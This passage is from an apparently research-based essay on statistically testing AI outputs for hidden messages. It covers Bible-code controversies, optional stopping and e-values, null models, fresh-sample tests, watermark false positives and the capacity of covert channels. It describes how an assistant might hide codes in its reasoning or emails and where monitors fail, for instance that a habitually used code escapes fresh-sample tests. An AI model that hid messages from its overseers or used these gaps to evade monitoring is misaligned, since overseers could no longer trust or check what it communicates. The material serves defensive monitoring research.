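The critics then asked Simcha Emanuel, a historian at Tel-Aviv University, to compile appellations for the same rabbis without seeing the original list. They ran three experiments with his data, each producing four p-values. The lowest was 0.233 in the first experiment, 0.404 in the second and 0.254 in the third, before correcting for the use of four measures. After the critics pointed out some differences in style from the first list, Emanuel revised his third set, which then gave a corrected p-value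 of 0.066.

The text was also a problem, because adding or removing one letter destroys every sequence that runs across that point. When the critics deleted ten letters at random places in Genesis, the result became 4,000 times weaker on average, and 50 deletions eliminated it. Scribes copied the book by hand for centuries, and its spelling had almost certainly changed by much more than that.

### The proponents' answer

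In his reply, *A Refutation Refuted* (1998), Witztum argued that the *War and Peace* demonstration broke the rules for choosing appellations and used names found by months of searching for ones that worked. Havlin, he said, had not known which names would succeed. If that is right, it does not matter how arbitrary Havlin's decisions were, because he could not have picked names to produce the result.

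Witztum also pointed out that Havlin had later listed some appellations he had left out by mistake or for reasons he could no longer remember. Seven of them were the right length and appeared in Genesis as letter sequences, and adding them made the result 20 times stronger on one measure. Someone picking names to get a good result would presumably have included them.

The critics answered that Havlin had set out his rules only in 1996, about ten years after the lists were ready, and that the lists did not follow them consistently. In a 1985 lecture, Rips had described how the researchers chose the names but had not mentioned Havlin, and their first two drafts thanked Havlin only for advice. In a later exchange, *Concerning Witztum's response to our article*, Witztum quoted Havlin's statement that he had prepared the list. An outsider cannot settle who is right, and the statistical result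 depends on the answer, which is a serious weakness.

They also disagreed about Emanuel's data. Witztum said that Emanuel had simply listed fewer names, which did about as well as a random selection of the original ones. In *Replication of the famous rabbis experiment*, McKay and Kalai disputed the calculation and made a different comparison. They argued that if the code were real, the best-known names should work best, and Emanuel had mostly chosen those. Yet a similar number of names that appeared only on the original list did 250 times better. Obscure names also leave a compiler the most freedom.

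A committee with members from both sides tried to settle a related claim by Harold Gans, who had found a similar effect using the cities where the rabbis were born or died. It appointed outside experts to collect the place names and did not tell them how it would analyse the data. *The Gans Report* (Bar-Natan, 2002) gives the results of the committee's two experiments. The true matching ranked 463,406th out of a million in the first and 578,075th in the second, close to the middle both times.

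The argument continued in Aumann, Furstenberg and colleagues' *Analyses of the "Gans" Committee Report*, where committee member Isaak Lapides refused to endorse the findings because the experts' data contained dozens of errors. Misspelt names could indeed hide a real effect. The chairman, Robert Aumann, accepted that there were errors but still counted the failure as evidence against the code. He had once thought the case for the code was ironclad. He now found it hard to believe that anyone had manipulated the data, but even harder to believe in the code. A monitor needs to reason about base rates in the same way.

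### Why the permutation test could not help

Witztum and his co-authors shuffled the dates but kept the names the same. If someone had chosen the spellings that lay closest to the right dates, the true matching would do much better than the random ones, because nobody had chosen spellings to suit those. A fair test would have required choosing a new set of names for each of the 999,999 random matchings, with just as much effort to make it succeed. Control texts such as Isaiah don't solve the problem either, because the names would have been fitted to Genesis.

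Just thirty choices between two acceptable spellings allow more than a billion different lists. If each list has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an extreme result in a text with no hidden code, about a thousand of them will produce one on average. Someone compiling the list doesn't have to try them all, because they can keep whichever spelling helps at each step.

A monitor can make the same mistake by compiling a list of suspicious words after reading the outputs, or by leaving out transcripts that don't fit the pattern. Even a correctly run permutation test on the remaining data will then give a tiny p-value that reflects only the choice of words or transcripts.

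### Monitoring that never stops

An AI model in daily use keeps producing outputs, and a monitor might test the growing collection every evening until a pattern appears. Researchers in other fields do much the same when they add participants to an experiment and test again. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* points out that they often consider this legitimate because larger samples are normally better.

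*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the error rates for medical trials in which two treatments are equally good and researchers repeatedly test the accumulating data at the 5 per cent level. The chance of a false positive rises from 5 per cent with one test to 14 per cent with five, 19 per cent with ten, 37 per cent with 100 and 53 per cent with 1,000. Ten independent tests would have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The increase is slower here because successive samples overlap, but a false positive is still certain if the testing never stops.

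E-values offer a way round this. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money left after a fair bet of £1 against that hypothesis. If the bettor keeps reinvesting the money, the amount after several bets is the product of their e-values. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 1 in 20, however many bets the person makes. More generally, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality.

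Suppose the company's assistant normally closes one email in ten with "Kind regards", and the monitor suspects that a secret arrangement has raised this to three in ten. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains that the simplest e-value is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under the suspicion divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. An email with "Kind regards" gives 0.3/0.1 = 3, and any other closing gives 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the null hypothesis is true, the average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, as it should be.

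The monitor starts at 1 and multiplies by 3 after each new email that closes with "Kind regards" and by 0.78 after each one that doesn't. Suppose five of the first 19 emails have that closing. The product is then 3⁵ × 0.78¹⁴, or about 7.2, which is below the threshold of 20, so the monitor continues. If the 20th email also has the closing, the product rises to 21.6, and the monitor can reject the usual rate of one in ten with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, even though they checked after every email and could have stopped at any time. If the rate had stayed at one in ten, the product would have tended to shrink by about 11 per cent per email. The six emails that first made the monitor suspicious can't be included in this calculation, because they are the reason for running it.

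This freedom to stop at any time makes the test somewhat less sensitive. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a monitor who fixes the maximum number of observations in advance can use a threshold below 1/α. The monitor may still stop early, but continuing past that maximum could raise the error rate above α.

A team of monitors may also test a different suspicious phrase every week, with no final test, so it cannot divide α by the total number of tests. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) presents a method called e-LOND that limits the false discovery rate in an endless series of tests. The team assigns each test a share of α in advance, and the shares add up to no more than 1. For example, test number *t* could get a share of 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Before any discoveries, a result counts as a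 discovery if its e-value is at least 1/(α × share). Each discovery lowers the threshold for later tests. With these shares and an α of 5 per cent, the tenth test would need an e-value of 2,200 after no discoveries, or 1,100 after one.

This works even if the tests depend on each other in unknown ways. *e-GAI* (2025) notes that an older family of methods requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, which is rarely true in practice. But e-LOND's thresholds soon become very high, so a team that tests every passing suspicion will have little chance of detecting a real message later.

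### Fixing the test before the outputs exist

Kass drew a comparison with clinical trials, where researchers follow a strict protocol because every departure from it creates another chance to find a surprising pattern. A monitor can do the same by writing down which feature to test, which prompts to use, how to clean the text, how to calculate the statistic, what threshold to apply and when to stop. The monitor should give a dated copy to someone else before collecting new outputs.

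Checking a pattern on new text is much easier with an AI model than with the Bible, because the text of Genesis is fixed and a model can write another thousand sentences in minutes. If the acrostic search finds nine words in the first thousand sentences, the monitor can look for the same nine in the next thousand. With random letters, the chance that any of them appears again is about 2 per cent, so a repeat would be worth investigating even though the first search tried so many patterns. If the monitor cannot generate more text, they can search half of what they have and leave the other half unread until they have written down a test.

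Fresh outputs are useful only if the monitor has no choices left to make about them. The second list of rabbis was a fresh sample, and reportedly nothing else had changed, but someone still had to decide what to call each rabbi. Where such judgement is unavoidable, whoever decides should not know which choices would help, as with Emanuel. The monitor can also use the new outputs only once. If the test fails and the monitor adjusts it and tries again on the same text, that text becomes part of the search.

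McKay and his co-authors applied this principle to one of their own suspicions. They noticed that the two lists of rabbis had given more similar results on one measure than 99 per cent of random splits of the 66 rabbis. Because they noticed this only after seeing the data, they drew no strong conclusion from it. They then checked Gans's experiment with cities, which used the same rabbis, and found a similarity that occurred in fewer than one in 500 random splits.

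A pattern that survives a test on fresh outputs could still be an artifact, while a real message that a model sends only once would fail the test because it would not appear in the fresh outputs. A monitor who finds a single odd acrostic can still look at what its supposed reader did next, but the acrostic itself is very weak evidence after a search that was expected to find nine by chance.

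## What would the text look like with nothing hidden in it?

The acrostic calculation treated all 26 letters as equally likely to begin a sentence, but in English they are not. Suppose that 20 per cent of sentences begin with T, 12 per cent with A, 5 per cent with H and 2 per cent with L. The probability that four consecutive sentences spell "halt" is then 0.05 × 0.12 × 0.02 × 0.2, or about 1 in 42,000, compared with 1 in 457,000 under the old assumption. A monitor that searched 1,000 sentences at a time for "halt" alone would find it by accident about once in 42 searches, rather than once in 460.

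A null model is an explicit assumption about what outputs look like when nothing is hidden. The monitor uses it to judge how surprising a pattern is, and every p-value depends on one. In the simplest null model, all words are equally likely and independent of each other. Almost any real text of reasonable length will fail a test against it.

Words differ enormously in frequency. "The" accounts for about one English word in 20, while most words in a large dictionary account for fewer than one in a million. Words also cluster in particular texts. If a word made up one in 1,000 words overall and its appearances were independent, only about one 1,000-word text in 270 would contain it five or more times. But "invoice" will easily appear that often in a letter about an unpaid invoice, and may then not appear at all in the next hundred letters. Neighbouring words depend on each other too, so "regards"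 nearly always follows "kind" at the end of an email. A monitor who ignores these patterns will get tiny p-values everywhere, even when the outputs contain no hidden signal.

### Random typing also looks like language

Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in a text is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, with the most common word ranked first. The second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. If the garbled words in a trace follow this pattern, a monitor might take that as a sign that they may be the vocabulary of a secret language.

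In 1957 the psychologist George Miller showed that random typing produces a similar curve. A monkey at a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar might hit the space bar 18 per cent of the time and each letter about 3.2 per cent of the time. Any string of letters between two spaces counts as a word. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes any particular one about 32 times rarer. A word 26 times further down the ranking is therefore about 32 times less common, rather than the 26 times expected under Zipf's law. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the monkey's text has a slope of about −1.06, compared with −1 for Zipf's law. With *K* letters and a space probability of *s*, the slope is −(1 − ln(1 − *s*)/ln *K*), which is close to −1 for any ordinary keyboard.

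Miller's monkey types all words of the same length equally often, so its curve falls in steps, as *The Random Division of the Unit Interval and the Approximate -1 Exponent* (2015) illustrates. Wentian Li made the same point about random texts in 1992. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) treats random typing as a null hypothesis for Zipf's law and states that the law would contain no relevant information about language if nobody could refute that hypothesis.

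The random-typing explanation of Zipf's law can be refuted, but only with evidence other than the Zipf curve itself. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that real words of the same length differ greatly in frequency, and that their lengths do not follow the exponential distribution that random typing produces. The curve alone doesn't help a monitor faced with a garbled trace. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that any model trained on real text will show Zipf-like token frequencies anyway.

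### Five comparisons for one suspicious phrase

Suppose an AI assistant plans a company's deliveries, and a monitor notices that the phrase "clean slate" appears six times in one 2,000-word reasoning trace. How surprising that is depends on the null model.

The weakest null model worth considering draws each word independently at its usual frequency. If "clean" is one word in 5,000 and "slate" one in 100,000, "clean slate" should appear about 2,000/(5,000 × 100,000), or 0.000004, times in a 2,000-word trace. Six appearances would be practically impossible under this model. But it would also flag "New York" or any other common phrase.

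An n-gram model chooses each word based on the *n* − 1 words before it, using counts from ordinary text. With *n* = 2, it uses pairs of words. If "slate" follows one in 50 uses of "clean", the expected number of appearances of "clean slate" rises 2,000-fold, to 0.008. The model preserves common phrases, but its text doesn't stay on a subject, because words more than *n* − 1 back don't affect the next word. Six appearances of "clean slate" in one trace still look impossible under this model, and so would repeated uses of a customer's name.

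A larger *n* helps only up to a point. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, most of which never appear in any collection of text, so the counts soon become too sparse to use. With a very large *n*, the model just copies passages from the collection.

The monitor can also build a null model from the trace itself, by dividing it into blocks such as paragraphs and shuffling the sentences within each block. Each paragraph keeps its subject and any clusters of words. The shuffled trace still contains "clean slate" six times, so this method can test where the phrase appears but not how often. If the phrase comes in the first sentence of six different paragraphs, each with five sentences, random order would produce that placement with probability (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. But a writer who abandons a plan will naturally begin a new paragraph by saying so.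 Shuffling destroys any order that has an ordinary meaning, so the test would raise a false alarm here.

Another comparison is to give the same prompt to a different language model, or to an earlier checkpoint, which is a copy of the same model saved partway through its training. The resulting text has the right grammar, subject and task, but lacks the habits peculiar to this model. For example, training might have left the model with a tendency to write "let me start with a clean slate" whenever a plan fails. If no other model does this, the phrase would stand out sharply in the comparison, even though it is only an artifact of training.

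The strongest of these null models is a set of fresh samples from the same model, with the same prompt and settings. They preserve both the model's habits and the details of the task. If that day's deliveries were hard to schedule, the assistant will have to start again many times in the fresh samples too. Fresh sampling removes only what was particular to the original run. The remaining false alarms come from unrecorded differences between the runs, such as a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every request. The monitor also needs everything the assistant read during the original run, such as traffic reports, because the fresh runs must get the same material.

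### A test with 999 fresh samples

The monitor noticed "clean slate" in one trace, so a fair test needs another trace. Suppose the monitor decides in advance to count the phrase in the next day's trace, and finds it five times. The monitor then runs that day's prompt another 999 times and counts the phrase in each result. If *m* is the number of fresh samples and *b* is how many of them have a count at least as high as the suspicious trace, the p-value is

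*p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *m*)

Suppose 140 of the fresh traces contain "clean slate" five times or more. The p-value is then 141/1,000, or 0.141, so repeating the phrase that often is not unusual for this model on this prompt. Under the n-gram model, the probability would have been well under one in a trillion.

The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the suspicious trace counts as one of the samples. If it came from the same process as the other 999, all 1,000 traces are interchangeable, and the suspicious one is equally likely to have any rank. Its chance of being in the top 141 is then 141 in 1,000. Tied counts can only make a false alarm less likely.

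Many people use *b*/*m* instead, which looks natural but can give a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why this is dangerous when there are many tests. It gives the example of a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero. No correction for multiple comparisons could remove those 30, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A monitor who tested 30,000 phrases this way would likewise find about 30 that seemed certain to be codes, even if none were.

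The correct formula also shows how many samples a test needs. With 999 samples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If the monitor could have noticed any of 3,000 coincidences, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.05/3,000, or 1 in 60,000, which takes at least 59,999 fresh samples. At 2,000 words each, the assistant would have to write about 120 million words. Testing a single phrase chosen beforehand requires far fewer samples.

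If only two of the 999 fresh traces had matched the suspicious one, the p-value would have been 0.003. That would be good evidence that the original run differed in some way from the fresh ones, though the cause might only be an overnight update to the provider's software.

### Comparing whole sets of outputs

A monitor who doesn't know which phrase to look for can compare two collections of text with a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that both collections come from the same distribution, meaning that any given text is as likely to appear in one as in the other.

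Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for customers who use a model through an API, which returns text without giving access to the model itself. The customer gives the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model to get two collections of responses. For any two responses to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where their tokens match. It adds the average count for pairs within the first collection to the average for pairs within the second, then subtracts twice the average for pairs with one response from each. If responses match at 12 positions on average within each collection and at 10 between collections, the result is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. This number estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

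With an average of ten responses per prompt and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median sensitivity of 77.4 per cent to changes such as watermarking and compression of the model. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced text that differed from that of Meta's released models. Some differed from the original more than a different model would have. Compression or a badly implemented setting can cause such differences.

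Even harmless differences in the software can produce a positive result. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that copies of the same model could be quite far apart by this measure, even at a reputable provider. Small differences in the prompt can have the same effect. In *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025), a change as trivial as dots in a person's name shifted the distribution of responses. Collecting more responses makes this problem worse, because the test can then detect smaller differences.

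One remedy is a composite null hypothesis, which covers a range of innocent conditions. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses this to catch providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers choose different temperatures and system prompts, and some apply penalties that discourage repetition. The method scores how improbable each response is under the advertised model, relative to a typical sample from that model. It adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch's scores center on zero, which removes much of the effect of those settings. It then counts the responses that still score more than 3 standard deviations above the expected level.

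To set the threshold, the researchers simulated honest providers under 16 to 19 configurations, found the 95th percentile of the count for each, and used the highest. On 26 real services that appeared honest, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When a provider replaced 10 per cent of 200 responses, sensitivity ranged from 33 to 100 per cent for the main substitutes.

The researchers calibrated adapted versions of two older tests, one by Gao and colleagues and one by Zhu and colleagues, in the same way. Both had a sensitivity of zero in that comparison. Zhu's test compares one response to each prompt with about 100 from a reference copy, and checks whether that response is equally likely to take any rank among them. A broader null model prevents false alarms, but it can easily leave a test unable to detect anything.

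A monitor who controls the server can narrow the null model by recording the seed, the number that determines all of the decoder's random choices. A rerun with the same seed should reproduce the same trace, apart from the effects of rounding. *DiFR* (2025) notes that this allows far less variation than comparing distributions does, because many different texts can fit one distribution equally well.

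### What a million tests of clean text revealed

Researchers have tested null models most thoroughly in watermark detection. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a method that uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at every step. The model then raises the scores of the green tokens, so watermarked text contains more of them than expected by chance. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

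Let γ be the share of the vocabulary that is green, *T* the number of tokens in the text and *g* the number of green ones. Clean text should contain about γ*T* green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1 − γ)) if their colours are independent. The test statistic is the distance from the expected number, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*)/√(*T*γ(1 − γ))

With γ = 1/4, the expected number of green tokens in a clean text of 256 tokens is 64, and the standard deviation is about 6.9. A text with 92 green tokens has a *z* of just over 4. If *z* follows a normal distribution, clean text has a *z* above 4 only about three times in 100,000.

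This seems to avoid the difficulties with word frequencies. When the key is random, a given token after a given context has probability γ of being green, however common or rare it is in English. But the formula still assumes that the colours are independent. Early studies had checked it on only about 500 clean texts, so few that a detector with ten times the expected false positive rate would most likely have flagged none of them.

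*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) tested each version of the detector a million times, on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys each. It found far more false positives than the theory predicted. One unwatermarked passage, about a genus of thrips (small insects), had a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

The passage contained a long run of line breaks. The same token after the same context always gets the same colour, so repeated text counts the same evidence many times. Suppose 100 of the 256 tokens are copies of one token in one context. With probability 1/4, all 100 copies are green. The other 156 tokens contribute about 39 more, for a total of about 139 green tokens and a *z* of about 10.8. With probability 3/4, the 100 copies are all red and *z* is about −3.6. The average number of green tokens is still 64, as expected in theory,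 but the results vary much more.

Fernandez and colleagues replaced the normal approximation, which is poor for short texts, with the exact binomial probability of getting at least *g* green tokens. They also counted each combination of context and token only once. In the example, the 100 copies count as one token, so *T* falls to 157. If that token is green, the text has about 40 green tokens where chance predicts 39.25, and *z* is 0.14. With both changes, the false positive rates matched the theory, except for a slight excess in a version of the watermark that ignores context.

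The 2023 study that introduced the method already warned about repeated phrases and suggested not counting them. Such phrases are common in human writing too. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives literary examples, such as Mark Antony's repeated "Brutus is an honourable man". It proves that the best possible detection rule for one widely used watermark includes discarding repeats. For another watermark, a detector also has to allow for different tokens that follow the same context, because their scores depend on the same random numbers.

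Detectors that skip repeats have since done well in large tests. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's watermark on a million clean Wikipedia passages, and the false positive rate never exceeded the intended one. In *VOW* (2026), a detector set to flag one clean text in 100,000 flagged six in a million, fewer than the expected ten. A detector might also do well because of a lucky key, so *DenMark* (2026) tried 100 keys on clean text with an intended false positive rate of 1 per cent. The actual rate averaged about 0.6 per cent, and no key's rate exceeded 1 per cent.

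A test that works in one language can fail in another, just as good results from Stegdetect did not carry over between camera photographs and web images. *ByteMark* (2026) scores text by the bytes that computers store it in, rather than by tokens. When the test counted every repeat of a combination, clean English web text never scored above 4, but clean Chinese text did in 0.48 per cent of tests, about 150 times the theoretical rate. Counting each combination only once reduced the Chinese figure to zero in 7,500 tests.

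Skipping repeats does not help when the watermark depends on how words relate to each other. *TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark for models that fill in the words of a text in no fixed order. It divides the vocabulary into three colours and favours certain combinations of colours among nearby tokens. Tokens with similar meanings tend to get the same colour, so that the watermark can survive when someone replaces a word with a synonym. But related words also tend to occur near each other in unwatermarked text, which can produce the favoured combinations by chance.

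Arabi and colleagues scored 300 texts of random tokens for a model called Dream. The average *z* was 0.02 and none exceeded 4, as the theory predicts. For 300 natural texts the average was 1.07, and three of them, or 1 per cent, exceeded 4. That is about 300 times the theoretical rate, and testing only random tokens would have missed it. An alternative way of grouping words by meaning, with only two colours, wrongly flagged 60 per cent of clean texts. For another model, LLaDA, natural text scored below zero on average, so the same threshold was stricter than necessary. They therefore recommend setting the threshold for each model on its own unwatermarked text.

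The clean text also has to be the right kind. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) examined detection thresholds across eleven languages. For one combination of watermark and model, the threshold was wrong because the reference sample included texts in which the model had answered in the wrong language. Removing those texts solved the problem, which was possible because it is easy to tell what language a text is in.

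### Can anyone know that a reasoning trace is clean?

Wikipedia passages make a good reference for watermark detection because their writers did not have the watermark key. Anwar and colleagues argue that no such reference exists for encoded reasoning. Collecting benign traces would require already knowing which traces contain encoded reasoning, which is what the test is meant to determine. They add that normal reasoning varies considerably between models and training methods, so a reference from one model may not suit another. Asking a language model whether a trace looks suspicious doesn't solve this problem, because the model's answer also depends on some notion of what normal text looks like.

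A tester who chooses the secret at random can do without clean text. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a test for whether somebody has trained a model on a protected dataset. The owner picks random pairs of words as a secret key for watermarking the dataset. If a suspect model never saw the dataset, its outputs contain no information about which pairs the owner picked, so the words in those pairs should appear together no more often than the words in other pairs. The random choice replaces a null model for English. A monitor looking for somebody else's code can't rely on this method, because the monitor did not choose the code at random.

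Fresh sampling also avoids the circularity, because nobody has to certify the comparison traces as clean. The null hypothesis in the "clean slate" test was only that the suspicious trace came from the same model, prompt and settings as the other 999. A small p-value would therefore be valid evidence that the trace departs from the model's usual behaviour, even if that behaviour is itself suspect.

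But the test can detect a code only if the model rarely uses it on the prompt being tested, because the fresh traces will also contain any code it uses often. Suppose the assistant learned in training to write "clean slate" as a code for ignoring a customer's complaint. If it writes the phrase every time it plans these deliveries, all 999 fresh traces will contain it and the test will find nothing. If it writes the phrase in 10 per cent of runs, about 100 fresh traces will contain it, and the p-value for its presence will be about 0.1. Taking a million samples instead would make that estimate more precise but would not lower it.

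The objection is therefore correct for the case that worries Anwar and colleagues most. A model that learned to reason in code during training would presumably do it regularly, so its fresh samples would be full of the same code. The objection is much weaker when a model sends a message only once, or when someone changes a trace after the model has written it.

Changing the prompt can expose some habitual codes. If the assistant that writes to suppliers always closes with "Kind regards" before a price rise, the monitor could remove the price information from the prompts and check whether the closing line changes. A change would show that the closing line depends on that information, although the company's style guide might be the reason. The monitor needs some idea of what the code is about to know what to remove.

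An earlier checkpoint might also help, if it dates from before the model had any reason to develop a hidden code, but innocent training changes a model's writing too. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, using a small learning rate, and compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with those of the original. After just 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time. A monitor who compares a finished model with an early checkpoint should therefore expect to find a difference whether or not the model has learned a hidden code.

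Anwar and colleagues accept that statistical comparisons that take little compute could still be useful for initial screening. For closer examination, they propose measuring whether a trace helps a suspected receiver more than it helps a comparable reader who does not know the code.

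## How much information could an output carry unseen?

If an assistant closes every email with either "Best wishes" or "Kind regards", its choice of closing can give a reader who knows the code at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A monitor can calculate the limit for a whole text in the same way and reject any claim that the text hides a larger message.

This gives only an upper limit. Rewording a text destroys much of what its exact form could carry. A sender who wants to stay unnoticed may have to send less than the limit allows, and current models manage even less. The limit can be hundreds of times higher than the other figures, so a claim about how much a model "could hide" means little unless it's clear which figure is meant.

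### Entropy sets a ceiling

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is before it happens. If the possible tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

The customer-service assistant in Hydari and Iqbal's toy example had four possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Their entropy is 1.39 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely tokens. The entropy rises to 1.78 bits at a temperature of 2 and falls to 0.69 bits at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of zero the decoder always takes the most likely token, so the entropy is zero.

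Suppose a hidden message *M* influences which text *X* comes out. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing the message reduces the uncertainty about the text:

*I*(*M*; *X*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *M*)

The last term is the uncertainty about the text that remains once the message is known. It is never negative, so the text cannot carry more than *H*(*X*) bits about the message on average. *H*(*X*) is the sum of the entropies of the tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. If a model averages one bit of entropy per token, its sampling choices over 500 tokens can therefore carry at most 500 bits.

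Some claims fail this test. For example, a ten-token reply from such a model cannot contain a random 128-bit encryption key, because ten bits would narrow the possible keys by a factor of only about 1,000.

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured the entropy of answers from Meta's Llama 2. Answers to general instructions averaged 783 bits in 1,274 bytes, and those to mathematics questions averaged 521 bits in 807 bytes. A byte is about one character of English, so both come to a little over 0.6 bits per character, or about 2.5 bits per token at four characters per token.

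With ideal compression, a reader who had the same model would need only about 783 bits to reconstruct another typical answer to a known instruction, so in theory each answer could hide another of the same length. The upper limit on hidden information will therefore rarely rule out a short message.

The ceiling is also an average, and a text made of unlikely tokens can carry more hidden information than a predictable one. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) therefore calculates the theoretical capacity of a particular text by adding up −log₂ of the probability of each token that appeared. In the toy example, denying the request counts as 5.7 bits and looking up the order as 0.65. A model could exceed the ceiling by abandoning its usual probabilities. If it used all 50,000 tokens on its list equally often, each would carry 15.6 bits, but the text would be gibberish.

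### The ceiling depends on what the monitor knows

A text can carry information from the prompt as well as from sampling. Suppose the company's assistant runs at temperature zero and has learned to write "Kind regards" exactly when its prompt says that the buyer will accept a higher price. Its sampling adds no information, but the supplier still learns one bit from the closing line because the supplier cannot see the prompt. The supplier can learn at most the entropy of the text given what the supplier already knows. A monitor who has the prompt could predict the closing line exactly by rerunning the model.

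A monitor can use such knowledge to lower the ceiling. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a server and is smuggling out a copy of the model in the model's ordinary answers. Existing methods of hiding data can use almost all the entropy of a response. But if the provider fixes the seed, a trusted second computer can check each token, and only rounding differences leave doubt about which token should have come next. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the amount of data an attacker could send by a factor of more than 200, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent. A 200-fold reduction would lower a 500-bit ceiling to 2.5 bits.

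Rinberg and colleagues note that their method does not protect against leaks that are part of the model's intended behaviour. The assistant that has learned to write "Kind regards" would pass, because the second computer would produce the same phrase.

### How much survives rewording

Roger and Greenblatt also measured how much hidden information survives a paraphrase. A program hid a random string of *n* bits in an answer, a second model reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. They counted how often it came back without a single error. If that share is *f*, and every other attempt yields nothing useful, the capacity in bits is

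*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2^*n* − 1)/(1 − *f*))

For long strings this is close to *fn*. A 32-bit string that arrives intact half the time, for example, counts as about 15 bits.

Several of the hiding methods tested carried more than one bit per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After GPT-3.5 reworded the answers, almost every method carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. The entropy of the Llama answers, which sets the ceiling on hidden information, was more than 600 bits per kilobyte, so almost every method carried less than about half a per cent of that ceiling after rewording.

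The 3-bit figure is an estimate for methods that people could devise in 2023, and a more capable model might find better ones. The formula also counts a string with one wrong bit as a total loss, which makes the capacity look smaller than it is, although two other ways of calculating it gave similar results. A paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning, so it will also preserve information carried by what a text says, such as its choice of example. Rewording hardly affected the quality of the mathematics answers, but it reduced the score for general instructions by 8 per cent.

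In theory, hidden messages should be fragile. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, studied a monitor who alters texts instead of just reading them. If the sender and the reader share no secret key, the number of alterations needed to destroy the message grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. Making the text 100 times longer therefore requires at most about ten times as many alterations, so a message spread over a longer text can be destroyed by altering a smaller share of it.

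### How much text a monitor needs

In *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) define capacity more strictly, as the amount of data a sender can hide without detection. That amount depends on how far the hidden message shifts the text from its usual distribution.

The standard measure of this distance is relative entropy. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

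where the sum covers every possible observation *x*. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Natural logarithms give it in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

Take the assistant that normally closes one email in ten with "Kind regards" but would do so in three out of ten under a secret arrangement. If the arrangement exists, the relative entropy is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), or 0.154 nats per email. This is also how fast the logarithm of the monitor's e-value grows on average. To reject the usual rate with an error rate of α, the e-value must reach 1/α, so the number of observations needed is roughly

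ln(1/α)/*D*

For α = 5 per cent, this is 3.0/0.154, or about 19.5 emails. In the earlier example, the e-value passed its threshold at the 20th email.

The same rule works for tokens. A relative entropy of 0.01 nats per token is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57 per cent of the time. With an α of one in a million, the monitor needs 13.8/0.01, or about 1,400, tokens. Lowering α to one in a billion raises that only to about 2,100. A weaker signal has a larger effect: if the coin landed heads 53.5 per cent of the time, *D* would fall to a quarter of its value and the monitor would need about 5,500 tokens.

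These figures assume that the monitor knows both distributions exactly and that every token adds independent evidence. A monitor who has to guess the code will need more text. A wrong null model is worse, because innocent deviations from it accumulate just as a signal would. If clean text differs from the null model by 0.01 nats per token in the direction the monitor is testing for, the test will also tend to flag clean text after about 1,400 tokens.

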